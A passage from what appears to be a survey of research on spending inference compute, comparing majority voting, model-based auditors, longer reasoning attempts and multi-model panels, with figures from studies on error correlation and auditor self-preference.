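*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports results for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on three sets of proofs, with false rejects limited to 5%. Majority voting over 16 judgments caught 38.4%, 69.2% and 35.9% of the wrong proofs, while the structured audit caught 70.4%, 84.7% and 58.0%. Training the part of the audit that tests the proposed errors gave the same performance with about a quarter of the compute. If audits like these also work on problems with short answers, auditing could overtake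 voting at a much smaller budget than Singhi and colleagues found.

A poorly designed audit may not be worth using at any budget. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a single model rated each candidate answer from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, on a scale of 0 to 10. On every benchmark, the ratings either achieved almost none of the possible improvement from better selection or made the selection worse.

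None of the above comparisons between voting and auditing used a 2026 frontier model, although some of the papers are from late 2026. The workers were Llama 3 models, Qwen2.5 models and open-weight reasoning models from 2025. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), which compares its auditor with either 8 or 19 samples depending on whether input tokens are counted, also uses open-weight models. The structured audits ran on gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini. The researchers chose these models because they were weak, to imitate problems that a model can't solve reliably.

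A stronger model may give better verdicts and need fewer audits, but it also leaves fewer errors for an auditor to catch, so it could change the result in either direction. The three MATH results from Singhi and colleagues fit this pattern. Auditing needed 4 times the compute to match voting with Llama-3.3-70B, 8 times with Llama-3.1-8B, and 64 times with Qwen-2.5-7B, but Llama-3.3-70B also gained the least from auditing. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest used a prompted auditor while the other two used trained ones.

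## A longer attempt by the worker instead of a second reader

Voting and auditing both divide a budget among separate calls. A system can instead use the budget on one longer attempt, by raising the token limit or asking the model to think for longer. All of the reasoning then stays in one context, so the model can find and fix an earlier mistake without a new call having to read the work first. The system also gets only one answer, so it doesn't need a vote or a scorer to choose between several. However, if the model misreads the question at the start, it may use the whole budget on the wrong problem, while a new sample might have read the question correctly.

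### Attempts that ran out of room

When a token limit cuts off an attempt before it reaches an answer, the attempt looks like an error that a second call can fix, but the worker may only have needed more tokens. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how much of a checker's apparent benefit comes from such truncated attempts, using Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model, on the 500 problems of MATH500.

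The basic attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens. If it ended without a final answer, a short extra call used the end of the reasoning to supply one. The system could then use up to 4,096 more tokens on a check. The alternative was a single attempt of up to 8,192 tokens with no check. The token counts are averages over all problems and include everything the model read or wrote.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
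|---|---|---|
| Attempt limited to 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 |
| The same, then a check of every attempt | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| The same, then a check of selected attempts | 76.3% | 7,104 |
| Attempt limited to 6,144 tokens | 68.0% | 4,759 |
| Attempt limited to 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 |

A small trained classifier chose which attempts to check by predicting whether a check would repair each one. It used the attempt's text and signs such as its length, rather than disagreement between samples, and sent 48.2% of attempts to be checked. This method and the longest attempt differ in accuracy by only one or two problems, but the longest attempt used 28% fewer tokens.

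The 4,096-token limit cut off 45.4% of the attempts. Of the attempts that finished, 98.2% were correct, compared with 11.9% of the truncated ones. Checking every attempt raised accuracy on the truncated attempts to 48.7% and slightly lowered accuracy on the finished ones, to 97.8%. The entire benefit came from the truncated attempts, where checking added about 84 correct answers, while it lost one on the finished attempts.

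The longer attempt seems to have repaired the same cases. If it was as accurate as the short attempt on the problems the short one finished, it must have solved about 49% of the unfinished ones, almost exactly as many as the check did. It used 811 extra tokens per problem, while the selective check used 2,791. A longer limit uses few extra tokens because only the unfinished attempts need them, and those attempts continue from where they were. A check has to read the attempt and then start reasoning again.

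Truncation can also inflate an auditor's score. With these figures, a rule that accepts every finished attempt and rejects every unfinished one would accept 91% of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones, giving a discrimination J of 0.88 without any model call. An auditor tested on attempts this short could get an excellent score just by noticing which ones are incomplete.

Dip and colleagues' checker is the same Qwen3-4B model as the worker and may replace the answer, so it is not an auditor in the strict sense. Its prompt asks for at least two checks of the proposed answer, such as substituting it back into the problem or solving the problem another way. If a check fails, the model repairs the answer. An auditor that could only accept or reject answers could not have helped with the truncated attempts, because the system had no second sample to submit.

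The instruction to check mattered. With a different prompt, which asked it to continue the attempt and revise it if necessary, the model reached 43.0% accuracy on truncated attempts and 72.0% overall. Choosing better cases to check would have added little. Even with perfect knowledge of which checks would help, the same number of checks would have brought accuracy only to 77.7%.

### Harmful flips

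A second call that may change the answer can also make a correct answer wrong, which is called a *harmful flip*. The change in accuracy is the share of answers that the call fixes minus the share that it harmfully flips. On MATH500, checking every attempt fixed 18.7% of all answers and harmfully flipped 2.2%, for a gain of 16.5 points.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the worker was right to begin with. If it is right with probability p, the check fixes a fraction r of wrong answers and flips a fraction h of right ones, then accuracy improves only if

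(1 − p) · r > p · h.

Dip and colleagues also ran tests on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Their results imply the following rates when the model checks everything.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers flipped | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 59.0% | 46% | 3.7% | 75.5% |
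| GSM8K | 93.4% | 19% | 1.3% | 93.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.5% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 72.3% |

On GSM8K, checking did not change overall accuracy. The check was 14 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to flip a right one, but right answers were 14 times as common. The token limit had truncated only 38 of the 1,319 attempts. Checking gained 14 correct answers among those 38 and lost 14 among the attempts that had finished. The selective method checked 3.0% of attempts and kept the gain without turning any right answers wrong, reaching 94.5% using 1,335 tokens per problem. The 8,192-token attempt also reached 94.5%, using 1,157 tokens per problem, slightly fewer than the short attempt because fewer attempts needed the extra call to supply an answer.

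On CommonsenseQA, where truncation was uncommon, the check was about as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one. Because about three quarters of the answers were right to begin with, accuracy fell from 76.49% to 72.32%. On a question about where a heifer's master lives, for example, the model dropped the correct option after the check. An attempt with its check used 4,794 tokens, slightly more than two plain samples. Choosing at random between two plain samples would have kept accuracy at about 76.5%.

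A vote over five samples raised accuracy to 78.38% but used 11,343 tokens per question, about five times as many as one attempt. At least one of the available answers was correct on 85.18% of the questions, so better selection could have added up to 6.8 percentage points.

Dip and colleagues report no harmful flips for the longer attempt, but this follows from the definition, since no second call could change its answer. The longer attempt was a separate run, so it may have missed some problems that the short attempt solved. Their results show that a longer limit can beat a check on mathematics and that voting can beat a check on everyday knowledge. They didn't test voting on mathematics or a longer limit on CommonsenseQA, so the results don't compare a longer limit with voting.

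### One agent or several with the same thinking budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one longer attempt with several ways of dividing the same budget. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require combining several facts to find an answer. The workers were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

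The single agent received the whole budget for one call. In the sequential system, a planner divided the question into steps, a series of agents worked through them, and a final agent combined their results. In the debate, two agents answered and criticised each other before a final agent gave the answer. The closest arrangement to auditing was an ensemble, in which several workers answered independently and a judge picked the best answer. Averaged over the four models and two benchmarks, accuracy was:

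| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent was 8.5 points ahead of the ensemble. By 10,000 tokens the lead had shrunk to 0.6 points, because the single agent had almost stopped improving while the ensemble's workers now had enough tokens to reason. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the ensemble had the highest accuracy at the two largest token limits, with 71.9% against 69.2% at 10,000, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

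The budget counts only intermediate reasoning, not prompts, so it leaves out the text the judge read. Counting that text would make the ensemble look worse. The ensemble also used a judge instead of a vote to choose its answer, so the experiment doesn't compare a longer attempt with plain redundancy.

### How far the information-loss argument reaches

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with the data processing inequality, a theorem about what happens to information as it passes from one step to the next. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context that a single agent can see, and M the messages that the other agents receive. If M comes entirely from C, then

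I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can lose facts about the answer but can't add any. The best possible guess based on C is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible guess based on M.

When an auditor reads the question and the worker's complete output, its M is the same as C, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and the argument gives no reason to prefer the longer attempt. The argument does apply to an auditor that sees only part of the work, such as the one that Montgomery and colleagues gave only the final write-up, not the reasoning. It also applies to the auditor's reply, since a bare yes or no discards whatever else the auditor worked out.

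On many tasks, though, the worker already has the information it needs, and the difficulty is in computing the answer. For example, a large number completely determines its prime factors, but they can be hard to compute. The theorem compares ideal guessers with unlimited computation, so it can't be used to decide whether a system's next thousand tokens should go to the worker or the auditor.

The argument also requires that the messages contain nothing from outside C. An auditor that runs a program or looks up a fact breaks this assumption, and one built on a different model may contribute information that the worker lacks. The theorem doesn't rule out improvements from either kind of auditor.

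Tran and Kiela recognise a further exception for cases where a model uses its context badly. They tested this by corrupting the context given to Qwen3-30B-A3B on MuSiQue, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. The single agent stayed ahead when they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the sequential system did better at 70%. Deleting tokens gave no such clear reversal, and the single agent kept its lead when they added irrelevant sentences. Several agents may therefore help when the source material is badly corrupted. The experiment corrupted the source text, not the worker's reasoning, so it doesn't show whether a fresh reader could correct a long, muddled attempt.

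### What a second agent pays to read

Besides using compute, reading can take room away from thinking. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, develop a theory for systems in which each agent has a fixed window for everything it reads and writes. If the window holds W tokens, the question takes q, the text from another agent takes m and fixed overhead takes c, then the room left for thinking is

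g = W − q − m − c.

They find that accuracy rises with this room along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = p_max · g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ).

Here p_max is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited room, g₀ is the room at which it reaches half of that, and κ sets how steeply accuracy rises. The model gets almost nothing right when it has less room than a solution needs, and more room hardly helps once it has well over that amount.

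Their measured values for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro are a ceiling of 49.9%, a g₀ of 437 tokens and a κ of 3.7. The average question takes 258 tokens, the overhead takes 64 and a message from another agent takes 320. In a window of 1,200 tokens, an agent that reads no message has 878 tokens left for thinking and an expected accuracy of 46.4%. An agent that reads a message has 558 tokens left and an expected accuracy of 35.5%. The message would have to raise the model's ceiling by more than 15 points to make up for the lost accuracy. In a window of 2,500 tokens, it would only have to raise the ceiling by about 0.1 points.

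With 2,048 tokens for thinking in every case, reading another agent's answer had a small effect that differed by model. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 3.8 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.0 on GSM8K, but raised the accuracy of Falcon3-7B, another open-weight model, by 4.1 and 2.3 points. So for Qwen2.5-7B, reading was a bad use of tokens even when it didn't reduce the number available for thinking.

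Having a model reread its own draft has the same drawback. Nguyen and colleagues had five open-weight models revise their answers twice. In the smallest window, the revisions lowered accuracy on every benchmark, by 1.3 to 44.3 points. The largest gain in any window was 6.7 points.

If the second agent has its own context window, as a separate auditor call usually does, it doesn't reduce the room for thinking. The only remaining drawback is the compute used for reading.

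### When more room stops helping

Raising the token limit lengthens an attempt only if the model would otherwise have hit the old limit. In Dip and colleagues' experiment, 22.8% of the MATH500 attempts were still cut off at 8,192 tokens, and the last increase in the limit had added 8 points while using 365 more tokens per problem. Longer attempts were still worthwhile there, and a limit above 8,192 might have beaten the selective check.

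Tran and Kiela found little improvement beyond 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, partly because the models didn't use all the tokens they were allowed. As a single agent with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only about 260 tokens of visible reasoning per MuSiQue question. To get longer reasoning, they added a prompt that asked for possible interpretations of the question before the answer. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on MuSiQue from 33.8% to 36.9%, but lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 27.1% to 24.8%.

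The models in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments stopped even sooner relative to their limit. Given up to 8,192 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B finished after about 275 on GSM8K and about 535 on MMLU-Pro. At that point more samples were the better purchase:

| Worker and benchmark | One long attempt | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 88.9% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 49.5% | 49.8% |
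| Falcon3-7B, GSM8K | 81.5% | 91.4% |
| Falcon3-7B, MMLU-Pro | 46.5% | 55.3% |

Debate's advantage came from having several answers to vote on. Plain voting did as well without any messages, and matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of model, benchmark, window and group size.

This result appears to contradict Tran and Kiela, who found that a single agent did at least as well as debate at 500 tokens or more. The tasks differ, and Nguyen and colleagues' models had not learned to reason at length, so they couldn't make use of most of the budget. Nguyen and colleagues also ended their debates with a vote, while Tran and Kiela had a final agent choose the answer. The two studies don't show which difference matters most.

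The share of attempts that hit the token limit is therefore a better guide to whether the worker needs longer attempts than the limit itself. When that share is large, raising the limit probably repairs more answers per token than adding an auditor does. Once nearly all attempts finish, the remaining errors come from attempts that had enough tokens, and the choice is again between more samples and an auditor. The strongest worker in these three studies is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Nguyen and colleagues expect models that reason for thousands of tokens to hit the limit even at much larger windows than those tested, so a limit that is generous for a 7-billion-parameter model could still truncate a frontier model of 2026.

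## When the auditor makes the worker's mistakes

An auditor that uses as much compute as a worker sample is worth running only if it catches the worker's mistakes, and it can't catch mistakes that it also makes.

Suppose an auditor accepts 90% of correct answers. It shares the worker's misconception on a fraction b of the wrong answers and accepts all of those, and it accepts 10% of the other wrong answers. Its false accept rate is b + 0.1(1 − b), so its discrimination is

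J = 0.8 − 0.9b.

If the auditor shares none of the worker's errors, J is 0.8, and on a two-answer task two audited samples beat a vote among four samples at any solve rate between 0 and 90%. If the auditor shares half of the worker's errors, J falls to 0.35, and the two audited samples beat the vote only at solve rates below 67.5%.

An auditor can make different mistakes from the worker if it runs on a different model or has different information, such as test results, retrieved documents or the final state of the files an agent changed. Even with the same model and information, it may make different mistakes if it answers a different question, such as whether one particular step is valid.

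### Models that audit their own answers

Lu and colleagues tested how much the choice of model matters, using 37 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters from seven families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

Lu and colleagues measured *verifier gain*, which is the accuracy of the answers the auditor accepts minus the worker's overall accuracy. If a worker is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the auditor accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. This estimates how much accuracy improves when a system draws samples until the auditor accepts one. They tried this with 144 worker-auditor pairs and a limit of ten attempts, and pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more.

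Auditors from a different model family than the worker gave the largest gains, and self-auditing gave the smallest. Models that solved more problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Reasoning training had a similar effect. It improved the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4% and of the Qwen2.5 models by 8.2%, but made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers. After the training, they gained less from auditing themselves and more from auditing other families.

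Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a second check to find. They found phrases like "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. They also found that auditors accepted more wrong answers from workers whose solutions resembled the auditors' own.

Verifier gain probably exaggerates the contrast between self-auditing and auditing other models. A worker that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points. When a strong model audits itself, the worker is also strong, while most of the other models it audits are weaker and have more room to improve.

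The measure also pools problems of different difficulty, which can overstate the gain for the same reason that average accept rates overstate the precision ceiling. Lu and colleagues compared each system with a single sample, although ten audited attempts can take 20 calls. Their results help with choosing an auditor but don't show that any auditor beats a vote.

Strong models accept more of their own wrong answers, which room for improvement can't explain. Their remaining mistakes may be more convincing to any auditor, as Zhou and colleagues found. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from any preference models have for their own mistakes. They had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images, then had every model judge the wrong answers of all six without being told which model wrote them.

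The analysis controlled for how lenient each auditor was and how convincing each worker's errors were. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the auditor had produced the answer itself. At these ratios, an auditor that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of comparable wrong answers of its own. All six models showed the effect.

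### How often different models give the same wrong answer

Switching to another family helps only if its models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this using published answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two gave the same answer.

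When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random. Suppose an auditor solves each problem again, accepts the worker's answer if it matches its own, and fails half of the problems the worker got wrong. It would accept 30% of the wrong answers at HELM's rate of agreement, but only 17% if the errors were random.

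Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and it also rose with accuracy. For two models from different companies on HELM, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 52% agreement if both are one standard deviation below average in accuracy and 74% if both are one above. Models from different companies can still make the same errors. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

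Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all questions and takes account of how confident each model is. It is called CAPA and equals

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer when each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what that chance would be if the models kept their accuracies but answered independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right 60% of the time on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or 41.3%. If they actually agree 65% of the time, CAPA is 0.40.

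Goel and colleagues then had nine open-weight judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without a reference answer. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since good judges resemble good models. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama-3.1-70B was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

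They also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. Faulty answer keys could explain some of this rise and some of the rise in the HELM data. If a question has the wrong answer marked as correct, two good models that both answer it correctly count as sharing an error.

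Lu and colleagues found that stronger models are better auditors of other families, but they averaged over many workers, most of them weaker than the strongest auditors. The two studies of shared errors found the most similarity between models that were both accurate. A strong auditor may therefore help a weaker worker from another family a lot and an equally strong worker much less. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how similar the frontier models of late 2026 are.

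The models in a panel can still make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by six or more of Iyengar's eight judges. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, that share would have been only about 15%.

### Auditors that relay the worker's conclusion

An auditor can also share a worker's error by reading the worker's conclusion and adopting it, even when the two are different models. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tests this with a simulated supply chain. Six agents each handled one step, such as manufacture or freight, and filed a report. One of the first five steps contained a defect, and an auditor had to name that step. The workers ran on GPT-4.1 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, and the main auditor ran on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

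The auditor received the agents' reports and some initial documentation. Each agent that raised an alarm described the problem and named the step it suspected. In 95% of the episodes, the auditor named a step that at least one agent had suspected. When no GPT-4.1 Mini agent had suspected the right step, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five steps. With the raw documentation instead of the reports, the same auditor named the right step in 60.3% of these episodes.

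Arslan then deleted the suspected step from the reports and changed nothing else. The table shows how often each auditor found the right step in episodes where no agent had suspected it.

| Auditor | Workers | With the field | Without the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.0% | 28.1% |
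| GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | 76.5% |

The field misled even the stronger auditors. GPT-5 did little better than the much smaller Qwen model with the field in place, and improved less than Qwen when it was removed. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate in both conditions but still gained 30 to 39 points without the field. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each judged only about 200 episodes per row, while the Qwen model judged thousands.

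Removing the field also discards correct suspicions. When an agent had suspected the right step, removing the field lowered the Qwen auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7% with GPT-4.1 Mini workers and from 80.6% to 71.6% with Claude Haiku workers. The frontier auditors lost 17.5 and 30.0 percentage points with GPT-4.1 Mini workers, but their losses with Claude Haiku workers were too small to distinguish from zero.

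For the Qwen auditor, removing the field therefore improves overall accuracy only if the agents' suspicions omit the right step in more than about a quarter of episodes. They omitted it in 27% of the Claude Haiku episodes, and overall accuracy barely changed. In a second simulation, of a software delivery process, removing the field raised accuracy by 48 to 61 points when the suspicions were wrong and did not measurably lower it when they were right.

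False alarms also spread to the auditor. When an agent reported a defect that didn't exist, the Qwen auditor blamed an innocent company in 34.4% of episodes with GPT-4.1 Mini workers and 62.6% with Claude Haiku workers. It raised no alarm in any of the 7,996 episodes where there was no defect and no agent reported one. Arslan takes this as a sign that the auditor originates almost nothing, but raising no alarm was correct in those episodes.

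### Auditors with more evidence

In the supply chain, fuller documentation helped the auditor a great deal. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for claims in research reports written by AI systems. Among checkers running on GPT-4.1, those that relied on short search excerpts were right 52.5% to 58.5% of the time. One that retrieved whole documents and asked follow-up questions about each was right 83.4% of the time, at an estimated $1.16 per claim.

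The higher spending doesn't explain all of the difference. A version that checked ten related claims together was 76.3% accurate at $0.21 per claim, compared with 69.1% for an existing research agent at $0.18. Giving that agent a deeper search raised its cost to $0.28 and slightly lowered its accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also had one agent judge between its own verdict and another agent's, using the evidence both had collected. In every pairing, the final verdict was more accurate than the other agent's alone. It made little difference whether a stronger agent audited a weaker one or the reverse, so they conclude that the available evidence limits the audit more than the auditor's skill at weighing it does. However, the combined system used two full searches and a judgment, and they did not compare it with a vote among three searches.

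An agent working on a computer can also get new evidence by running its program or inspecting the files it has changed. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that checked their own work on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. When a check reported an error, it was right 92.65% of the time on average, but many wrong results passed the checks. One likely reason is that the agent chooses what to test, so its tests may also miss a requirement it overlooked while working.

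### A different question for the same model

An auditor that uses the same model to solve the problem again may repeat the worker's mistakes. When Jin and colleagues had models answer the medical questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, the new answer matched the old error in 79% of cases. An auditor that accepted the worker's answer whenever the two matched would therefore have a J of at most 0.21.

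Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. When the model's fresh answer disagreed with one it had accepted, they asked what visible detail would distinguish the two. In a new context, the model then looked for that detail in the image without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned its observation into a verdict. This method caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted but also rejected 12.1% of the correct ones.

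The models originally accepted an average of 71.0% of wrong answers. At that rate, the new check would lower the false accept rate to about 54% and raise J by 0.05 to 0.17, depending on how many correct answers the first audit had accepted. This is a modest improvement for a check that takes several extra calls.

Jin and colleagues developed this into a method called MirageCheck, which lowered false accepts by 14.6 points compared with the best auditor that did not see the proposed answer. The method uses the same model throughout, so the improvement comes from the procedure rather than a second model. They have not shown that it beats using the extra calls for more worker samples.

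### A second auditor or a second worker

When a different model audits the worker, any gain may come from diversity rather than from auditing, because the system could also use the second model as a worker. Suppose that, on a two-answer task, the worker is right 60% of the time and a second model 70%, and that the two make independent errors and use equal compute. Three votes from the worker are right 64.8% of the time. If the second model instead audits one of two worker samples by solving the task again, the system is right 69.6% of the time, so auditing appears to add almost five percentage points.

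But counting the second model's answer as a third vote gives the same 69.6%. The audited system improved only because it used a better model, and it still did worse than a single call to that model, which is right 70% of the time. Three votes from the second model are right 78.4% of the time. Auditing can beat a mixed vote only if the second model judges the worker's answers more accurately than it solves the problems itself, which on this task means a balanced accuracy above 70%.

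Using different models as workers has limits too, because they tend to fail on the same problems. On MATH, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, and each model solved the same 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 expected if their failures were independent. Agents also have failures in common. On SWE-bench Verified, 175 systems all failed to resolve the same 26 of the 500 issues.

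In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much mixing different models helps with rough numerical estimates. They used 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and averaged the estimates on a logarithmic scale. Across questions, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.906 if they came from the same model and 0.591 if they came from different models. By their formula, 30 answers from one model were equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, and answers from 30 different models would be equivalent to 1.65.

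Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team that used only the best model. If one model is clearly stronger, using it for every attempt may be better than adding others for diversity.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. One review by Opus in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two Opus reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Opus.

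The experiment also used planted errors rather than Opus's own mistakes, so it doesn't test whether Opus overlooks the errors it tends to make. Song matched the number of reviews rather than the compute, and could not verify all the records of the Opus reviews.

An experiment to separate the possible explanations would give several systems the same compute on the same problems. In each system, a second model would audit the first model's samples. Which explanation the results support would depend on which systems outperform the others.

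| What the second model beats as an auditor | What this would show |
|---|---|
| The first model as auditor | The second model is a different or better judge |
| A vote over samples from both models | Auditing adds more than diversity alone |
| A vote over samples from the second model | The second model is worth more as an auditor than as the only worker |

Lu and colleagues made only the first comparison, and not at equal compute. Iyengar and Fortuna and Bertalanič measured what a second model adds as a worker, but did not compare that with using it as an auditor. A test that takes less compute is to measure how accurately the second model judges the worker's answers and how often it solves the same problems. If its balanced accuracy is no higher than its solve rate, there is no reason to use it as an auditor instead of a worker on a two-answer task.

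## Auditing only the answers in dispute

On a task with two possible answers, an audit can change the result only if the samples disagree. When two samples match, the system submits the same answer whichever one the auditor picks. A system can therefore draw two samples, submit their answer if they match, and audit them only if they differ. Checking for a match takes almost no compute. It also takes no training, unlike the classifier that Dip and colleagues used to choose which attempts to check.

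### Settling a tie with a comparison

Suppose each sample is right with probability p, independently of the other. When the two differ, exactly one is right. A further call reads both and picks the right one with probability c, so the system's accuracy is

p² + 2p(1 − p)c.

If the system draws a third sample instead, that sample settles the tie and is right with probability p. The comparison is therefore better exactly when c is greater than p. With p = 0.6 and c = 0.7, the comparison gives 69.6% and the third sample 64.8%. (If p is below one half, c also has to exceed 50%, because picking at random is right half the time.)

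Either way, the system needs a third call only when the samples differ. If a comparison costs as much as a sample, the expected cost is

2 + 2p(1 − p)

calls, which is 2.48 at p = 0.6 and never more than 2.5.

An auditor with discrimination J that checks one of the two disputed samples settles the tie correctly with probability c = (1 + J)/2. This exceeds p when J > 2p − 1, which is the same break-even rule as before. Auditing only disputed answers takes at most 2.5 calls on average instead of four.

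A comparison may use more compute than a sample because it has to read two solutions. If it also writes as much as a solution, it uses about as much compute as three samples. Since the first two votes cancel out, three new samples would settle the tie by their own majority, and the comparison has to be right more often than that majority. The majority is right 64.8% of the time at p = 0.6, where a comparison with c = 0.7 is still better, and 97.2% of the time at p = 0.9.

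The threshold for c is also higher when wrong answers never match. Two matching samples are then always right, but two different ones may both be wrong, in which case a third sample might supply the correct answer. If the system picks at random when all three answers differ, c must exceed (1 + p)/2, or 80% at p = 0.6.

Strong workers' samples rarely disagree, so few answers need an audit. On Ku's law school admission questions, the leading models' five samples all matched more than nine times in ten. Even if an audit used as much compute as ten samples, auditing only the disputed answers would add less than one sample's compute per question on average.

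### Accuracy on the disputed cases

The p and c in this rule, like the accept rates in the earlier formula, apply only to disputed tasks and can be far from their averages over all tasks.

Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, measured the difference on hard MATH-500 problems, using seven GPT-4o mini samples per problem as votes. One more sample from the same model was right 65.4% of the time overall, but only 44.1% of the time on problems where the votes split four to three between right and wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right about 86% of the time in both cases. Replacing one of the seven votes with DeepSeek's raised accuracy on the closely split problems by 24.2 points.

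A second model's accuracy can also fall sharply on disputed cases. On coding tasks, GPT-4.1 mini was right 87.0% of the time overall but 35.7% on close votes, though there were only 14 of those. When the two models in the mathematics test swapped roles, replacing one of DeepSeek's votes with a vote from GPT-4o mini lowered accuracy on close votes by 11.2 points.

That loss depends on how Shu counted votes. The main analysis marks each vote as right or wrong, which treats all wrong answers as the same answer and requires an answer key. With an ordinary vote, which counts each distinct answer separately, the loss shrank to 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

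### Samples that agree on a wrong answer

A system that audits only disputes misses every case where the samples agree on a wrong answer. With two independent samples and p = 0.6, this happens 16% of the time on a two-answer task, so even a perfect auditor can't raise accuracy above 84%. Of the answers the system submits without an audit, 31% are wrong.

Errors that the samples share make this worse. Krishnamaneni gives a formula for how often a majority is wrong when it leads by m votes. Let ε be a worker's usual error rate and q the probability of a shared failure, during which workers are wrong with probability 1 − ε. The majority is then wrong with probability

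q + (1 − 2q) / (1 + ((1 − ε)/ε)^m).

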